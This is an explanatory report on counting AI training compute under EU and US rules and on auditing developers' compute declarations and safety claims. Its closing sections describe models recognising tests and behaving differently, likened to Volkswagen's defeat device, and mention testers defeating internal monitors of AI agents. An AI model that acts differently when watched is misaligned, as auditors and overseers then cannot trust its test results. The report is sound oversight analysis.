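Counting lower-precision operations the same as higher-precision ones is easy to defend. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If regulators gave lower-precision operations less weight, a developer could substantially cut its declared total by switching to them, while losing very little capability.

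Whether to count safety work is more contentious. Casper and colleagues do not want compute thresholds to discourage developers from teaching models to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training, since it can also improve capabilities. The Commission's rule for training is simple to apply because it counts all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, whatever the purpose.

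### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. The developer also trained its own teacher model, generated private synthetic data, used full recomputation and abandoned some trial versions that its engineers learned from. None of its fine-tuning was only for safety. The figures below are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold is 10.

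| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recomputation | 0 | 2.4 |
| Abandoned trial versions | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **9.0** | **18.9** |

The model is below the threshold under the Commission's rules and well above it under the broader principles. Adding any one of the three excluded items would take the Commission's total over 10. That total is also uncertain, since a 30 per cent error could put the true figure at 11.7. An auditor should therefore examine both the calculation and each decision to exempt a piece of work.

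### Gaming and practicality

Casper and colleagues argue that narrow rules encourage developers to move work into exempt categories. For example, a company could use more compute to train a teacher model and less to train the student, then release a capable model with a small declared total. It could also publish a partly trained model and then treat it as a free, open resource. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators may want to count anything the same developer released in the roughly six months before the new project began.

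The teacher loophole is smaller where the law covers the teacher itself. Under the American laws, a developer that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. But a company could still use several teachers, each below the threshold. An unreleased teacher is a greater concern in Europe, where many duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market.

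The objection to a broad rule is that developers cannot always produce the figures it requires. An outside supplier may not disclose how much compute it used to answer a query. One research experiment may benefit six later models, with no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Erben and colleagues also warn that counting rules influence engineering. If merging two models doubled the declared total but improved performance only slightly, developers might abandon a useful technique to stay below a threshold.

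They try to limit the burden by letting developers leave minor activities out of detailed tracking if these total less than 20 per cent of all the compute, though regulators could still ask about a particular technique. This allowance would save a lot of work for a model far from the threshold, but it is too large for a model just below it. A developer that reported 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and omitted another 1.9 × 10^24 would have left out about 18 per cent of its total, and the full figure would exceed the European threshold.

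Casper and colleagues accept that some estimates and grey areas are unavoidable, but they would require an itemised report in which the developer justifies its estimates and exemptions. Regulators could combine this report with a narrower count, in which the headline total includes only the work that the Commission counts now and a separate list gives the approximate size of each large exclusion. Regulators could then see when developers were moving compute into exempt categories, and nobody would have to decide exactly how much an old experiment had contributed to a new model.

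Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer could avoid a single threshold by changing the kind of data it uses. Human-written data is expensive but takes almost no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot. Erben and colleagues see little benefit in a cost threshold. Developers would have to decide whether to include salaries and experiments, and regulators would have to adjust the threshold as computing became cheaper.

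### Training after the original run

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count later training toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The total would include the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. California's SB 53 has almost the same wording. A model that used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training would therefore cross the threshold if the developer used another 6 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

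The bill does not specify whether the earlier model must belong to the same developer. Suppose a small company downloads an open model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses another 10^24 to fine-tune it. A literal reading of the bill would put the new model's total at 1.01 × 10^26, although the company used only about 1 per cent of that compute. Under the Commission's test for modifications, the company would not take on a developer's duties until it had used about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, had a similar rule. It covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues.

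The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking provisions do not direct the Under Secretary to settle this question or to write rules on discarded runs, teacher models or synthetic data. Developers would have to interpret the threshold themselves until an official or a court did.

In the EU, a model's training compute total can grow after release, because the developer's later work on the model counts as part of its lifecycle. The European Commission expects the developer to keep monitoring this total. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold during an update, and the developer would then have to notify the Commission.

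### Whether compute is worth counting

Compute is only weakly connected to risk, however accurately it is counted. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses some models that it would once have caught. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the original training compute. A safety assessor would have to consider that gain, even though an accountant could reasonably ignore the compute that produced it.

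Developers also improve results by giving a finished model more time and computing power to work on each answer. A smaller model can then match a larger one on some tasks, although its training compute has not changed. Erben and colleagues exclude this additional compute from the threshold because it is used after training. That keeps the count manageable, but two models with the same declared total may differ greatly in what users can do with them.

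Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute does not measure every risk, but defend thresholds as a first filter that should lead to closer scrutiny. Lennart Heim co-authored both this paper and the study by Erben and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement on this point is not entirely independent.

The filter argument works well for models that a threshold covers unnecessarily, because a closer look can clear them, but it is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never get that look. The Commission's power to designate smaller models reduces this problem in Europe, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. The bill would require an official to review its threshold at least every two years and to consider improvements in efficiency when doing so. Those improvements are often a reason to lower a threshold, but the bill does not allow that.

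Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because an office with few specialists cannot assess hundreds. They also suggest that a threshold could be set at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. This would keep the number of models manageable, but it could release a model from scrutiny because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the first model was no less dangerous.

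The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate companies instead of individual models. A law might apply once a developer's total annual spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. A regulator would then have less reason to argue about whether a teacher model or an abandoned training run belonged to a particular model, since the same company paid for both. The regulator would still need another way to cover a small company that turned a powerful open model into a dangerous one at little cost.

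## Checking compute declarations against independent records

An auditor who knows which operations count can compare the declared total with records that somebody made for another purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, break this work into separate problems. Three of them concern compute:

- Did the developer describe the declared run correctly?
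- Did the clusters it declared also do work that it left out?
- Does it use clusters that it never declared?

Baker and colleagues had treaties between rival states in mind, but a regulator faces the same questions about a company. A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a developer could report one training run with complete accuracy and train a second model in a data centre the auditor does not know about. Someone who wants to hide a violation will choose the weakest check, so the chance of catching it is roughly that check's detection rate.

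| Record | Declared run | Undeclared work on declared clusters | Undeclared clusters | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log (which jobs ran on which chips) | Yes | Yes | No | Developer, or sometimes the cloud provider |
| Training software's speed log | Yes | No | No | Developer |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Yes | No | No | Developer |
| Cloud invoices | Yes | Partly | Yes, if rented | Cloud provider and developer |
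| Chip purchases | No | No | Yes | Chip maker, distributor and developer |
| Electricity meters | Partly | Partly | Yes | Utility and data-centre owner |

Outside records of compute use are less detailed than those the developer controls. A scheduler log can list every job to the second, but the developer's engineers may be able to edit it. An electricity bill is hard to fake because the utility keeps its own copy, but it combines the power used for training, serving customers and cooling in one figure. An auditor can use the outside records to test whether the logs are complete, and use the logs to explain the totals in the outside records.

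When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider is the auditor's most useful independent source. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Lennart Heim and others for cloud providers to act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. The auditor should get invoices directly from the provider, as financial auditors get bank balances from the bank, because a copy that passes through the developer is no longer independent.

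A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented, but often not what the customer did with them. A developer may spread its work over several providers, and an auditor who sees only one provider's bills will underestimate the total. Some providers have also invested in their customers, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider, so the auditor has to rely more on chip makers and utilities.

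### Reconciling a declared run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a dense model with 3 × 10^11 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that makes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 10 per cent below the American threshold. The scheduler log and the invoices, however, show 50,000 H100 chips in use for 70 days. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of that, the total is

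50,000 × 70 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The two figures differ by about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 17 days of computing by the whole cluster. The declaration could still be correct, because the auditor assumed the 40 per cent. It is correct if the chips achieved about 30 per cent, and the total stays below the threshold at anything up to 33 per cent. The declaration could also be correct if the chips achieved 40 per cent but spent some of the time on work that does not count.

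The auditor should request the speed log first, because it replaces the assumption with a measurement. To process 50 trillion tokens in 70 days, the cluster must have averaged about 8.3 million tokens a second, or 165 per chip. At 40 per cent utilisation, if every operation counted, each chip would have averaged about 220 tokens a second. If the log shows that rate throughout the run, the model trained on about 66 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, and the run crossed the threshold.

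A logged value of 165 supports the declared number of tokens, but the auditor still has to find out why the run was so slow. Full recomputation to save memory would explain almost all of the gap. The chips would then have performed eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Only 9 × 10^25 of these count under rules like the European Commission's.

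| Possible explanation | What to request | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow training | The speed log for all 70 days, and any engineering reports on performance | About 165 tokens a second for each chip, and a known cause such as slow connections between chips |
| Recomputation | The run's settings, and a short timed rerun with them | Full recomputation switched on, and a similar speed in the rerun |
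| Failed segments that the developer ran again | The scheduler's list of stops and restarts | Lost time that adds up to the gap |
| Other work on the same chips | Every job on each chip, with its owner and purpose | About 17 days of testing, customer service or idle time |
| A larger model or more data than declared | The final checkpoint, and the record of how far the software had read through the data | A file of about 600 gigabytes, and a count of 50 trillion tokens |

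The last row matters because a model with only 11 per cent more parameters than declared would reach the threshold. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up about 667 gigabytes instead of 600, which anyone with access to the file could see.

Several explanations may be true at once, so the developer should state how much of the discrepancy each one accounts for. The auditor can stop when the unexplained remainder is too small to be material, here less than 1 × 10^25 FLOP. If recomputation and failed segments account for 2.5 × 10^25, the remaining 0.5 × 10^25 could not take the declared total over the threshold even if all of it counted.

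Electricity records would help less here. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need at most 35 megawatts, plus whatever the rest of the data centre uses. Auditors can use the utility's meter readings to confirm that a cluster of about that size was busy for 70 days. But a chip uses power whether it is repeating a calculation or doing work that counts, so auditors cannot tell from the readings which operations to count.

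### Accounting for the rest of the chips

The auditor also has to check what the cluster did when it was not training the declared model. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and the auditor checks it. The data centre and auditor then work out whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation.

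In a 90-day quarter, the 50,000 chips supply 4.5 million chip-days, of which the declared run used 3.5 million. Even at their peak 16-bit rate, the chips could perform only 8.5 × 10^25 operations in the remaining million, so the cluster cannot have trained a second model past the threshold that quarter. At a realistic 40 per cent of that rate, they could have performed 3.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to take the declared model well over the threshold if the developer used them to train it further. The auditor therefore also needs an explanation for the remaining chip-days.

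Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors could use sensors to check the register. If a cluster did a lot of undeclared work, the declared jobs would seem unnecessarily slow, or the chips would use more power than those jobs needed. The unexplained 30 per cent utilisation in the example is one such sign. But auditors cannot yet predict precisely how long a correctly declared job should take or how much power it should use. The method is therefore suited to detecting violations that use thousands of chips for months, since smaller ones can fall within the margin of error.

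To find undeclared clusters, an auditor can compare the number of chips a developer bought with the number it can show. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 missing H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 293 days. Purchase records don't include rented chips, so the auditor would have to trace those through payments to cloud providers. Satellite images of new data centres and information from their suppliers can also help, though Baker and colleagues treat these sources as supplements because they are less robust.

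### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have long kept accounts of this kind. A state declares how much nuclear material each plant holds, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declaration. Over an accounting period, the plant adds what it received to its opening stock and subtracts what it shipped. The operator then measures what is there, and inspectors verify the measurements. The difference between the calculated and measured amounts is called material unaccounted for. A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and measures 546 at the end has 4 kilograms unaccounted for.

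Some difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is normal, since instruments are imperfect and material collects inside pipes. Inspectors compare the difference with the expected measurement error and with the amount that would matter, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. The gaps can become large over many years. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant was 206 kilograms short after handling about 6,900 kilograms of plutonium since 1977. Japan later cut the figure to 59 kilograms by allowing for radioactive decay and material lost in waste.

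Compute accounting borrows the structure of plutonium accounting, with chip-days available in place of the opening stock and declared jobs in place of shipments. Inspectors can measure plutonium again if the accounts look wrong, but they cannot measure past compute use again if a developer has lost or altered its logs. They can count the chips, but a chip that trained a model last month looks just like one that stood idle. The finished model remains, but inspectors cannot tell from the size of its weights whether it was trained on ten trillion tokens or fifty trillion.

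Auditors cannot remeasure the compute used in a past training run the way nuclear inspectors can reweigh material, so they depend much more on records made at the time. Researchers have proposed monitoring devices for data centres that would track compute use between visits, much as seals and cameras help inspectors keep track of nuclear material. Repeating part of the training run is the closest an auditor can come to a second measurement.

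### How many records to check

A training log can contain hundreds of thousands of entries, so an auditor has to check a sample. If a fraction q of the segments in a log are false, and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 1 per cent of the log's segments are false, each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. The size of the log hardly affects this result as long as the log is much larger than the sample. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to show that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting if 0.1 per cent of records were misreported.

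| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 11 |
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The right sample size depends on materiality. In the example above, a lie matters only if it hides at least 1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of the work in a run at the threshold. If the segments are equal in size and each false one hides only its own work, about a tenth of them would have to be false for the lie to matter, and 29 checks would be enough.

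These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The auditor chooses at random, and only after the developer has fixed the log. If the developer can predict the choice, it can make sure that those segments are in order.
- Each check recognises a false segment. If a check succeeds only half the time, the chance of finding one of the 1 per cent with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent.
- The auditor samples individual segments. If it checks a few long stretches instead, and the false segments are all together somewhere else, it may miss them all.
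- The log is complete. Sampling cannot find work that the developer never logged, which is why the auditor also has to account for the chip-days.

A clean sample means that if 1 per cent or more of the log's segments had been false, the auditor would probably have found one. It does not mean that the log is 95 per cent likely to be accurate.

A failed check may result from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states might monitor each other. If 1 per cent of honestly declared segments fail for technical reasons, checking 300 of them will produce about three false alarms. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its usual errors, and agreeing on how to investigate a failed check before one occurs.

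### Replaying parts of a training run

Checking one log against another may only show that the developer's records are consistent. Replay tests whether the training took place as described. During the run, the developer regularly saves the model's training state and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved state. The fingerprint lets the auditor detect later changes to the saved state without revealing its contents. The auditor then chooses a segment of the run, loads the state saved at its start, repeats the training steps on the same data, and compares the result with the state saved at the end.

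Several recent designs work this way. *SciCheck* (2026) chooses the segments with a random number generated only after the developer has committed its fingerprints, such as one derived from the next entry in a public ledger. *OVIG* (2026) also draws the segments after the commitment, then has a committee replay each one and vote on whether to accept it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning by an outside company and lists what a saved state must contain. Besides the weights, the auditor needs the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the training schedule, the step counters and the position in the data, because an honest segment will not reproduce without them.

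Even with all of these, two runs may differ slightly, because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. *SciCheck* allows for small differences. The alternative is to force the software to work in the same order every time. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this reduces training speed by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s. Some methods for dividing larger models among chips are harder to make repeatable.

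Replay also involves a trade-off between storage and compute. If the auditor divides the example run into 100,000 segments, replaying 300 of them takes 0.3 per cent of the original compute, or about five hours on the whole cluster. But the developer has to store 100,000 copies of the weights at 600 gigabytes each, or 60 petabytes in total. With 1,000 segments, the copies take up only 600 terabytes, but replaying 300 segments would repeat 30 per cent of the run. Replaying 29 would take only 2.9 per cent, so an auditor who sets the sample size by materiality can keep both storage and compute reasonable.

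*SciCheck* saves storage differently, by drawing the sample after each pass through the data and letting the developer delete the checkpoints that were not chosen. A frontier developer may go through most of its data only once, so it would have to draw samples more often than once per pass.

A successful replay is strong evidence but not proof. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate records of training it never did, and that auditors would need further tests to detect them. The auditor also needs somewhere to run the replay. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that rival states both trust "a tall order". A national regulator has an easier task. It could use its own secure cluster, or it could supervise the replay on the developer's chips if it made sure the developer had not tampered with them.

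### Recognising training from outside the chip

Replay checks work that the developer has declared. To find out whether a cluster also did undeclared work, researchers have tried to recognise training from physical signals. Serving customers takes only forward passes, while training adds backward passes and weight updates, which change how much power a chip uses and when.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. This does not slow the chip down or reveal the model or its data. However, whoever runs the computer could falsify the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents this. It therefore suits cloud providers monitoring their customers better than regulators monitoring a data centre's owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and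 memory signals for cases where the auditor trusts neither the computer nor the chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cable. They trained software to tell recordings of training from recordings of other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the software only on recordings of permitted work, so that it raised an alarm whenever the chip did something different. With this method, the auditor does not need to guess how a developer might disguise training.

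| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 1,610 five-second recordings from one H200 chip | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip, running a small model |
| Accuracy on ordinary work | 98.2 per cent, with 3.06 per cent of other work mistaken for training | 97 per cent | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Detection of disguised training | 95.2 per cent on average for unfamiliar disguises, but 43 to 87 per cent for the hardest | At least 99 per cent for three disguises; 48 to 88 per cent for a fourth, or at least 98 per cent with an extra test | All 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds |

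The results are impressive for methods that don't examine the model, but they come from small tests. At the observed rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours, 50,000 individually monitored chips would produce about 136,000 alarms a day. That rate is also unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. An auditor would have to look for patterns across many chips, which should be easier with large training runs because thousands of chips work on them together.

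The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer using them would need many more chips or much more time to do the same training.

A more worrying weakness of Kimpson's method is that its accuracy depends on the recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is making these recordings, the monitor may later classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Auditors would have to supervise the recordings closely and then test the monitor on work they know to be training, though this test does not catch every corrupted recording.

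None of these methods measures FLOP. In the example, they could help show whether the chips were used for training or for serving customers during the missing 17 days, but the auditor would still need the logs to calculate how much training took place.

### Network taps

A model's weights and its answers to customers have to leave the data centre through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on those cables and take a fingerprint of everything that passes in or out. The auditor would receive only the fingerprints. The auditor could later pick some at random and require the developer to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the data matches the fingerprints and fits the declared work. The device would also split the light in the optical fibre that carries the fingerprints, so that the developer could confirm that nothing else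 reached the auditor.

The device has been specified but not built. Its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The developer would have to store the original data for as long as the auditor might ask for it, and guards or cameras would have to make sure nobody added another cable. The device would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out unnoticed, but it would not prevent the training itself.

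Taps inside the data centre could reveal more. An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers where to put them. Taps on individual chips would capture the most data but would be very difficult to install, because the connections are built into the hardware. Taps between servers or racks would be easier to fit but would miss activity inside each server.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

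A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle prove that a run used less than 10^26 FLOP without showing the auditor the model, the data or the code.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed such a system for pre-training. Before the run, the developer commits to its data, initial weights and training procedure, and to a maximum number of FLOP. During the run, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while network taps provide a separate record. The auditor can then challenge any step. Each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the maximum, so a developer that commits to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP cannot produce valid proofs if it exceeds the threshold.

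Earlier methods were far too slow. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that these methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. The new design avoids most of that cost by checking random samples of the calculations instead of repeating them all. Its designers estimate that it would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training and that a working demonstration is about 36 months away.

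Neither figure comes from a working system. According to the paper, 13 problems remain open, and nobody has yet produced such a proof for the backward pass of a model with even a million parameters. If that turned out to be impossible, the system would need a redesign. It also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which many leading developers use. The system is still a research project and is unlikely to be ready for audits in the next year or two.

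### Reporting by the chips themselves

The chips could also keep their own records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed one of the first complete designs. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would briefly pause its work, copy the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage and record a fingerprint of that copy. The developer would later have to produce the training history that led to the copy, and inspectors would check it by replay. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering, and governments would track who owned each chip.

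Shavit worked out how many chips the inspectors would have to examine:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC)(1 − e^(−fM)))] × (M ÷ T)

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of M days, and p is the desired chance of catching a run of H FLOP that lasts T days. The company owns C chips, a is the number of FLOP each chip can perform per day, and f is the average number of fingerprints each chip records per day. The fraction H ÷ aTC is the share of the company's chips that the run would need, and the expression with e is the chance that one of those chips recorded a fingerprint during the period. Their product is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, so the calculation is the same as for sampling a log.

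Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s. It would need at least 4,000 of them to train a model with 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If each chip recorded one fingerprint every ten days on average, inspectors who examined 60 chips a year would have a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of the run. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, they would have to examine 771 chips a year. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of that size across ten million chips worldwide. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

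The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold H, because a fingerprint recorded before the model crossed H proves nothing. The example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP might therefore go undetected unless inspectors set H well below the legal limit. Shavit also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the security features needed.

Security is still the main obstacle. Many chips can already check that they run only approved software, and some can sign a statement about their work. But Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand a determined owner with physical access to the chip. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware faults after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s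 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### What an auditor can use now

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a determined developer could get around the first three until the technology improves substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware. Hundreds of people usually work on a large training run, so a company would struggle to keep all of them quiet. Neither method is reliable if only a few trusted employees know about the violation.

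For now, an auditor will mostly rely on logs, invoices, purchase records and interviews with staff. Replay is the technical method closest to practical use, because it needs saved checkpoints and computing time but no new devices. To use it, a regulator has to tell developers before training starts that they must save checkpoints, since they cannot recreate them afterwards. In the example, the auditor could begin by asking the engineers who ran the cluster why it achieved only 30 per cent, then compare their answers with the speed log.

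## Testing the evidence behind safety claims

When a compute declaration looks wrong, an auditor can keep requesting records until the figures agree, but records alone are seldom enough to settle a safety claim. The auditor first has to restate the safety claim so that evidence could prove it false.

### Tracing one claim to its evidence

Suppose a developer claims that its "safeguards block harmful biological requests". Nobody could test this claim as it stands, because the developer has not said which requests count as harmful, how often the safeguards must work, or whether they must stop someone who keeps rewording the same question.

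The auditor finds that the developer's frontier AI framework requires the safeguards to block at least 99 per cent of requests for help with making a biological weapon, a category that an annex defines. The main safeguard is a classifier, separate software that screens each request and answer. According to the test report, it blocked 99.5 per cent. The auditor then traces that figure through the company's files.

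| What the auditor traces | What the files contain | What the auditor notices |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Block at least 99 per cent of requests in the defined category | No limit on how often one user may try |
| Test design | 2,000 requests, written in English by biosecurity specialists | No other languages, uploaded files or long conversations |
| Raw results | 1,990 requests marked as blocked | The grading software counted partial answers as blocked, and specialists judge 20 of these harmful |
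| Model version | A fingerprint of the tested weights, which matches the released model | The developer loosened the classifier's settings a week after the test, to reduce false alarms |
| Exceptions | A list of 40 approved research customers who use the model without the classifier | The declaration does not mention them |
| Approval | A release form that the head of safety signed on 3 June | The final test report is dated 5 June |

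Without the 20 partial answers, the block rate is 98.5 per cent, and the safeguards no longer meet the developer's own criterion. The settings have also changed since the test, so it measured a version of the classifier that customers no longer use. The approval date may have an innocent explanation. The head of safety could have read a complete draft, so the auditor asks to see it.

The criterion itself is weak because it sets no limit on attempts. At a block rate of 99.5 per cent, one request in 200 gets through. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 200 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might suspend the account long before the 200th attempt, but the claim would then depend on account monitoring, which this test did not cover.

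A better claim would be that five specialists with ordinary accounts and 200 hours could not get a harmful answer, as the annex defines it, from the released model with its current classifier. The claim would not cover 40 approved research customers. An auditor could repeat that test, and a single harmful answer would disprove the claim.

Real safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in a classifier in its chemical and biological safeguards, which it had not noticed earlier. An auditor should therefore check both how a safeguard performed when tested and whether it has been running since.

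### What each procedure can establish

Inspecting records comes first because it is cheap and helps the auditor decide where to look next. Records can establish what the developer tested, on which version, and who approved the release. They cannot establish that the test was a good one, and they leave out whatever nobody wrote down. A large pile of them can also bury an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

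Next, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests on the released model and grades the answers independently. A model's answers vary a little between runs, so small differences are normal. If the developer reported one failure in 200 and the auditor finds ten in 400, where two would be expected, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reruns can expose faulty grading, invented results or tests run on a different version of the model. Because they use the developer's own questions, they cannot show that the questions were too easy.

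The auditor therefore also writes new tests. For the biological claim, specialists might use other languages, spread a request over a long conversation, or give the model a search tool. They should also test the model with the classifier switched off, to learn what would happen if the classifier failed. One confirmed harmful answer disproves a claim that nothing gets through, but repeated failure to get one is much weaker evidence, because a more skilled or patient team might succeed. The auditor should report who tried, for how long and with what tools, so that readers can judge the effort.

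Interviews help explain what the files leave unclear. An engineer can say why the company loosened the classifier and whether anybody objected. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than anything else. But people forget, and some will protect a colleague or their own job, so the auditor should ask several of them the same question separately and look for a record that supports the answer.

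The auditor then tests the company's internal controls, the routines meant to catch mistakes. If company policy forbids a release before the final test report, the auditor can compare the dates of the last ten releases with the dates of their reports. Other controls have to be tested by trying to defeat them. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October 2026, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Such tests can show that a control failed, or that it worked in the cases tested, but they cannot show that the company has a control for every serious risk.

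Finally, the auditor searches for evidence against the claim, such as incident reports, customer complaints, and messages from staff who disagreed with the release. It is particularly useful to request the results of every test of the safeguard in the past six months, including those the developer left out of its report. If the developer ran five tests and reported only the best result, the published figure is accurate but misleading. Finding no evidence against the claim does little to support it unless the auditor could search freely. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditors in other fields do.

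### When a model recognises the test

In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed its official laboratory test. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during it. The company admitted this to regulators in September 2015, after they threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. About 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

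The laboratories had measured Volkswagen's exhaust correctly, but their test followed a published routine, which made it easy for the cars' software to recognise. An AI model may also learn to recognise tests, from the style of the questions or an artificial setting, even if nobody at the company intended it. Investigators could eventually find Volkswagen's instructions in its software, but an auditor may find nothing comparable in an AI company's code and emails, because no engineer wrote the behaviour.

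In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that it had given models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average. When the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to produce longer, more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

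The experiment varied who was asking, which is not quite the same as varying whether the model thought it was being tested. But an auditor may seem much like a laboratory employee to the model, and even a small effect can matter when the criterion allows only one failure in a hundred.

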